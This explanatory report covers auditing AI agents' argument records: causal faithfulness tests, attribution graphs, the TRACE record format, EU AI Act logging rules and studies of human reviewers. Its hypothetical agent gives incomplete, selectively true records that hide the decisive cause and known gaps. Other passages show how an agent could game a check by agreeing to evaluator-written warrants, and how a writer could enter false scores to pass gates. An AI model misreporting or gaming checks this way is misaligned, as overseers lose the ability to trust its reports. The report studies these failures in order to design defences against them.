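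Deleting one item at a time can give the wrong answer when a decision has more support than it needs. Suppose either the tests or the maintainer's word is enough for the agent to approve version 2. Removing just one does not change the approval, so it would seem that neither mattered. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) addresses such cases in Dung's frameworks by borrowing a definition of cause from work on causal models. It sets an argument's status directly, regardless of its attackers, and separates causes from arguments that are only witnesses, meaning their status is held fixed during the test. In the upgrade example, the simplest remedy is to remove both reasons together.

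Deleting part of an input can also change the output simply because the input now looks abnormal. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) studies networks that take graphs as input, such as molecular structures. Removing a link can produce a molecule that makes no chemical sense and resembles nothing in the training data. If the output then changes a lot, the network is sensitive to that deletion, but the link was not necessarily a cause in the world the data came from. Similarly, an agent that receives a graph with a conclusion and no premises may refuse the upgrade because the record looks broken. Replacing a test result with a believable alternative is safer than deleting it.

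### Planting a cause

Editing the record tests only the reasons it contains. Finding out whether it omits a cause requires supplying a known cause, as in the hint test, and checking whether the record mentions it. For the upgrade, a company could run the agent on identical files 100 times with a neutral request and 100 times with an insistent one. Suppose the agent approves version 2 in 20 of the neutral runs and 70 of the insistent ones. If insistence never makes the agent more cautious, it accounts for about 50 of the 70 approvals. If only five of the graphs for those 70 approvals mention the user's insistence, then at least about 45 approvals have records that omit a decisive cause.

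The experiment cannot identify which 45 they are, and it detects only the causes that someone thought to plant. But it needs no access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor could run it. The auditor can use the provenance record to choose what to plant or remove. For example, software that logs every prompt will record the user's message whether or not the agent mentions it, and the auditor can then rerun the agent without that message.

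Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works internally. This applies to tests that plant a cause as well as those that edit the record. Consistency is still useful to measure for many audits, because a company mainly needs to predict what the agent will do when a premise changes.

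### Comparing the record with the model's internals

A more direct test would compare the record with the computation inside the model. Researchers might look for internal activity that represents the user's insistence, suppress it, and see whether the agent still approves version 2. If the agent no longer approved it, a graph that mentions only the tests would be unfaithful. This comparison requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have, and a reliable way to match internal activity to statements such as "the tests never exercise refunds".

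Attribution graphs, which estimate how parts of a model's input or computation contribute to its output, are a step towards this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested one such method, CAGE, on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers deleted the sentences that a method rated most influential and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat the existing methods it built on in all 80 comparisons in the main results. This is strong evidence that its graphs locate influential sentences better than those methods do, but the graphs may still be incomplete. Such a graph might show that the user's message influenced the approval without showing whether the agent treated the message as a reason, an order or a threat.

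*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies attribution graphs in systems that answer from retrieved documents. Correct answers tended to have deeper and better connected graphs, while the graphs of unfaithful answers were fragmented. The researchers designed a classifier to tell the two apart by graph structure alone. The paper applies "faithful" to answers, not to explanations, so the classifier might warn an auditor that an answer is unreliable, but it would not check whether an argument record gives the real reasons for the answer.

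Graphs drawn from the text of a chain are easier to obtain, but they depend on who or what draws them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a language model to extract graphs of how the steps in a chain depend on one another, then computes an unfaithfulness score from them. The paper also tests how much the choice of extractor matters by giving three models the same responses and instructions and comparing the resulting graphs and scores. An argument record that includes such a score should also name the extractor.

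### A justification that is not a causal history

None of these tests can yet certify that a particular record is faithful. Whether an auditor needs that depends on what is being audited. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is sound whatever led Claude to each step, because the kernel checks everything the theorem depends on. Similarly, whether version 2 is safe depends on the library, the tests and the payments, not on the agent's motives. A reviewer can start from the pressured agent's graph and still reach a sound decision by confirming the log, reading the policy and testing refunds.

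People also justify decisions after making them, and courts and companies routinely accept written reasons without investigating the writer's psychology. This works when someone else can test the reasons and present the other side. An argument about software is never complete in the way a formal proof is, so a motivated writer can mislead just by choosing what to include. Every statement in the pressured agent's graph is true, and the harm comes from the missing refund tests. When a reviewer has less trust in the agent's motives, someone other than the agent has to do more of the search for objections.

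To decide whether the agent may approve the next 50 upgrades without review, the company needs more than a justification for past approvals. It has to predict how the agent will behave in new cases, and reasons that did not drive the agent's past decisions are a poor guide to its future ones. A hidden motive also does more damage in an agent than in a single employee, because every copy of the agent may share it.

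None of the standards covered so far requires a field for this difference. AIF's RA1 could stand for the step that led the agent to approve version 2 or for a step that would justify approval, and the file would be the same. A better format would mark each inference as a justification or a claimed cause, and require every claimed cause to cite a test. The pressured agent's record would then mark the step from the test results as a justification and the user's message as a claimed cause, with a link to the runs in which the agent received a neutral request and held the version back.

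## Audit: verdicts, versions and responsibility

Suppose the company deploys version 2 and, three months later, customers complain that their refunds never arrived. An outside auditor opens the argument graph behind the decision and finds the statement that the tests never cover refunds. The graph looks the same whether the agent entered this statement before deployment or an engineer added it after the complaints. The auditor therefore can't tell from the graph whether the company released software with a known gap or nobody had noticed the gap in time.

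A record is auditable if an outsider can use it to establish five things. The last column gives invented entries for the upgrade.

| What the outsider has to establish | In the twelve-node AIF graph | What the record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what wrote each part | Only if somebody filled in optional attributes | The agent wrote I2, and a reviewer wrote I4 |
| Which rules and versions applied | Missing | The release policy, the semantics, the ordering principle and the agent's model, each with its version |
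| What somebody judged, and who | Missing, since even a PA-node holds a preference and no verdict | A named reviewer found the case undecided |
| What changed later | Missing, since an edit replaces the old graph | The reviewer added I4 two days before deployment |
| What action followed | Missing | The company deployed version 2 on 1 December |

Other formats fill some of these gaps. PROV can record authors and dates, the SACM drafts let several assessors judge one case, and GroundWork requires a person to approve a model's edits. None requires a record of what the company did next.

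### TRACE

Chang and Chang published TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) in July 2026 to cover judgements and actions as well as arguments. Each claim has its own JSON record with six groups of fields.

| Group | Main fields | Possible content for the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | `claim_type`, `reasoning_family`, `argument_scheme` | A practical claim, supported partly by expert opinion |
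| Anatomy | `premises`, `warrants`, `role_states`, `defeaters` | All tests passed, and passing tests indicate safe behaviour |
| Evidence and settlement | `evidence`, `source_credibility`, `criticisms`, `attack_graph` | The test log, and the objection to the step from the tests to safety |
| Causal | `causal_rung`, `identifiability_status`, `bounds` | Whether the evidence can settle if version 2 caused the failed refund |
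| Outcome | `final_status`, `failed_gates`, `missing`, `repair`, `cost` | Deferred until somebody writes and runs a refund test |
| Infrastructure | `writer_id`, `schema_version`, `policy_version`, `provenance`, `revision_history`, `consumer_actions` | The agent's identity, the policy in force, and the decision to hold the release |

The final status is accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. A gate is a condition that must be met for acceptance, however good the other scores are. Chang and Chang's appendix names the fields but does not specify their contents, so two developers could both follow it and still store a defeater in incompatible ways.

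The `role_states` field separates what the agent wrote from what somebody added. It records one of five states for each of Toulmin's roles, such as the warrant.

- Stated: the agent wrote it.
- Elicited: the agent supplied it in answer to a question.
- Reconstructed: the evaluator supplied it.
- Absent: nobody could supply it.
- Contradicted: the agent's own statements conflict about it.

The charity delta is the share of essential roles that the evaluator had to reconstruct, with each role weighted by how much of the argument depends on it. If the claim, the grounds and the warrant have equal weight and the agent leaves out the warrant, the score is one third.

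A warrant counts as "elicited" if the evaluator proposes a missing warrant, asks the agent whether it assumed this, and the agent says yes. This is a weakness because language models often agree with suggestions, so an agent could lower its charity delta to zero by accepting warrants that the evaluator wrote. The record should keep the question along with the answer.

Any program can write a TRACE record. The storage service checks the record against the declared schema version, then stores it or rejects it with a list of the violated constraints. It keeps nothing from rejected attempts, so an auditor could not tell that an agent had failed nine times before its tenth attempt passed. Stored records are append-only, so a correction creates a new revision and leaves the old one in place. Outsiders can rely on this only as far as they can rely on the company's control of its own database. The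 company could strengthen that assurance by giving a third party a hash of each record.

One rule links the records to events by forbidding any change to durable state without a record that carries a verdict. In the upgrade, the deployment system would not install version 2 without such a record. An auditor could then compare the lists of deployments and records. Any deployment without a record would violate the rule, though the rule doesn't require the verdict to be sound.

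Programs that act on records are called consumers. TRACE promises them four things.

1. Immutability: nobody changes a stored record.
2. Version legibility: every record names its schema and policy versions.
3. Self-containment: the verdict, the failed gates and the missing items are all inside the record.
4. Provenance: each field can be traced to the stage and inputs that produced it.

Consumers accept four obligations in return.

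1. Version pinning: they declare which versions they can read and refuse all others.
2. Failing closed: they never treat an incomplete or unreadable record as approval.
3. Authority separation: they decide what to do under their own policy, because a verdict on a claim does not grant permission to act.
4. Action write-back: they add what they did to `consumer_actions`.

Authority separation would let the company deploy version 2 on a test server and hold it back from customers, using the same record for both decisions. The fourth obligation can add to the record without violating immutability if each action creates a new revision and cites the revision that the consumer had read.

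### The flood rescue

Chang and Chang illustrate a consumer with a simulated flood that has stranded four residents. A planner proposes sending a boat through the short North Channel, sending a drone to inspect that channel, or sending the boat along a longer southern route that observers have reported open. A forecasting model gives the northern trip a success value of 0.92, but it gives that forecast a support score of only 0.28 and an out-of-distribution score of 0.82, which means the situation is unlike those in which its forecasts are reliable.

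1. The first record on the North Channel defers the claim that the boat can get through. It lists the failed gate, the missing item (a current observation of the channel) and a repair (a drone flight). The program that clears plans writes HOLD.
2. The drone flight has its own record, which clears the inspection and nothing else.
3. The drone finds debris. A new revision rejects the claim about the North Channel and links to the first version, which stays as it was.
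4. The southern route has a further record. The program writes CLEAR after a human commander approves the trip, and cites the version of the record that authorised it.

An auditor could later establish why the boat took the longer route, and that a forecast of 0.92 existed but nobody acted on it. The same process could apply to the upgrade: defer, test refunds, then revise the claim.

The numbers in Chang and Chang's example are invented to illustrate the format. The example also depends on the writer entering the out-of-distribution score honestly. If the writer had entered 0.2 instead of 0.82, and a high support score to match, the gate would have let the boat go. Chang and Chang acknowledge that gates can check whether fields are consistent but not whether they are true.

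### Comparison with AIF

Chang and Chang call AIF the closest earlier format to TRACE. TRACE mainly adds the adjudication they found missing from AIF, along with a revision history and the contract with consumers. They describe TRACE as a format for "*evaluated* arguments and the commitments they license".

AIF, however, defines precisely how an objection connects to an inference step, while TRACE does not specify the internal structure of `attack_graph`. The two could be combined by putting an AIF graph in that field and keeping TRACE's other fields.

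### When a model audits a model

Chang and Chang argue that language models natively reproduce associations in text and offer no interface for checking an inference. Yet in their reference design, models carry out many of the steps in writing and judging a record. Chang and Chang raise the objection that using a model to audit a model's reasoning seems circular if models cannot be trusted to reason.

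They reply that the schema turns an unreliable generator into a "checkable *proposer*". A model's output goes into a typed field, where programs, formal tests and comparison with human judgement can catch errors before anything becomes permanent. They add that someone has to measure how reliable the models are at each step.

This answers part of the objection. A program can detect a broken link or an invalid deduction, whoever wrote it. But if the agent leaves `defeaters` empty, the program has no entry to check, and finding a missing objection requires a reviewer who understands refunds. If that reviewer is another model, it can also make errors, including reporting problems in correct graphs. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* proposes debate between models only when the result is uncertain, and human review only for cases that no other method can decide.

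For panels of models that share errors, Chang and Chang give an approximate formula for how many independent judges the panel is worth, where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges whose verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A better test is to give an outside judge the record without the discussion that produced it and see whether the judge reaches the same verdict.

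The paper specifies an evaluation but reports no results. Its proposed benchmark, TRACE-Bench, would compare records with reference versions that at least two annotators had worked on. The two main measures are how often a system accepts an unsupported argument and whether the evidence requested in a deferral would affect the verdict. A further experiment would run two identical agents for several weeks, with one able to store memories only through TRACE. Chang and Chang write that if this agent did no better than the other, the schema would be "an archive, not an instrument". Until somebody runs these tests, TRACE is a detailed design for an auditable record, with no evidence that it improves decisions.

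### What the law asks for

Two provisions of the EU AI Act are relevant to such records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

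A coding agent that approves a payment library probably falls under neither article. A bank that refuses someone a loan based on an AI credit score could fall under both, because the Act's Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Lawmakers have postponed most of the high-risk rules. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the timetable in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 12, apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the rules apply.

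Article 86 is in a different chapter, so this postponement does not appear to cover it, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among the postponed sections, so it is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

The logging standards are unfinished too. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists the European adoption of the international standard for publication in June 2027. According to the German engineering association VDE, prEN 18229-1 covers how to implement logging, which events to log, monitoring after release, and what to put in the instructions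 for use.

None of these requires an argument. A log could show that the bank's system received an application at 10:04, returned a score at 10:05 and sent a refusal at 10:09, without containing any reasons. Article 86 comes closer to requiring one, since the main elements of a decision would normally include reasons. But a paragraph of prose could satisfy it, and it does not require objections, inference steps or a machine-readable format. A company that keeps argument records will do so for its own purposes or because a customer or sector regulator expects it.

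### Whether people find more errors

An argument record is also useful to an auditor only if people can review it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants had to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct and identify the faulty step. Readers of the interactive diagram found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for readers of ordinary prose. This is the study's best evidence for structure. The scores for judging correctness are weaker evidence because nine of the ten solutions each person saw contained an error, so marking every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the diagram's readers did.

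The diagram did not clearly beat the other two interactive formats, one of which was highlighted text shown a step at a time. No two formats differed statistically significantly in reading time, so the seven seconds the diagram seemed to save may be due to chance. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy, fault-finding and time, which is probably a copying error in at least two of the three.

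Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, ran a test closer to an audit. They built each explanation as an argument graph, with supports and objections, and derived a text version with headings and bullet points from the same content. Each of the 204 participants answered 15 questions and could change each answer after seeing a model's reasoning. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five of the 15. Half the design used verbal logic puzzles and half used visual puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes.

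| Effect of the graph compared with text | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the model's wrong answer | 12.7 points more often | 23.3 points less often |
| Accepting the model's wrong answer | 14.4 points less often | No significant difference reported |
| Rejecting the model's right answer | No significant difference reported | 18.6 points more often |
| Time per question | No difference | 28.2 seconds instead of 36.7 |
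| Satisfaction | Lower | Higher |

In the word puzzles, readers of the graph accepted wrong answers to hard questions 19.9 points less often, but they did not benefit on easy ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that the gains came mainly from people who said they enjoy demanding thought. A software release is much more like a word puzzle than a pattern of shapes, so the result is mildly encouraging for argument records. But each puzzle had one right answer, and nobody had to notice that a whole subject, such as refunds, was missing.

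Satisfaction scores can mislead, because people preferred whichever format served them worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph gave readers of visual puzzles a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning seem more credible. The shorter reading times fit the first claim, but their figures support the second less well, since the clearest harm was that people rejected right answers. An earlier comparison, *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023), also found that more people liked the graph, although the results were comparable.

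Prose can also create unwarranted trust. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first answer. Written explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI to switch 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations therefore barely helped these readers tell good advice from bad.

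Readers who become more sceptical of a model's text may still not change it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit text that a language model had written about scientific papers. They compared an interface that gave ordinary citations with one that broke the text and the papers into claims and evidence, then marked unsupported claims and points that the model had left out. Participants trusted the model less with the second interface, but they changed its text no more than with the first. They had limited time and found the display cluttered. A company that wants reviewers to act on a marked gap may have to give them more time, or block approval until somebody has responded to it.

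Learning the format also takes effort, which short experiments mostly miss. Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, point out that readers must learn a diagram's symbols before they can judge its argument, and propose a table and a structured report as alternatives. They also advise stating each assumption only once, because repetition can make an argument seem stronger than it is. Of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 17 had used structured notations and many liked them, but four were critical. One complained of unnecessary additions, saying that "arguments are about premises and reasonings."

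A company can store one record and show it as a graph, a table or prose. Reviewers could then use the format they find easiest to read, and a program could still check the record's structure.

### Secrets and missing objections

A company that records objections honestly also records known weaknesses. An attacker who read the upgrade record would learn that nobody tests refunds, and the report of the failed refund may contain a customer's payment details. The company therefore has good reasons to withhold parts of the record from the public, and sometimes from an auditor.

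Deleting those parts can change the verdict. Under the reviewer's preference for observed failures, version 2 counts as unsafe only while the objection about refund tests is in the record. If the company deleted that objection before publishing the graph, an outsider who reran the calculation would find the case undecided. The company could more safely hide the objection's text and keep its node, its links and a hash of the text. An auditor with permission to read the original could then confirm that it matched the hash.

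Objections that nobody writes down are harder to deal with. An engineer may worry that a recorded doubt will delay the release or later serve as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Developers may also have trained the agent to complete upgrades, which gives it little reason to look for obstacles. Outside reviewers can correct for the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case, but according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they usually review it only occasionally and near the end. They also tend to know less about the system than its developers, and Yu and colleagues note that the effort of finding the argument can lead reviewers to check its presentation more than its content.

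One remedy in *Assurance 2.0* is the countercase, a full argument for the opposite conclusion. The company could have a second agent or an outside engineer argue that version 2 is unsafe, and judge them by the faults they find. It could also make it normal for a release to go ahead with recorded and answered objections, so that a release with no recorded objections would look more suspicious than one with many.

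The event log provides a separate check if the agent cannot edit it. If the log shows that the agent opened the user's report of a failed refund, but the argument record omits it, the auditor has found an omission that checking the record alone could not reveal. Article 12 requires logs for other reasons, but this may be their most useful role in auditing an argument. The log cannot reveal the omission of a report that the agent never opened, so the auditor should also search the company's complaints for mentions of refunds.
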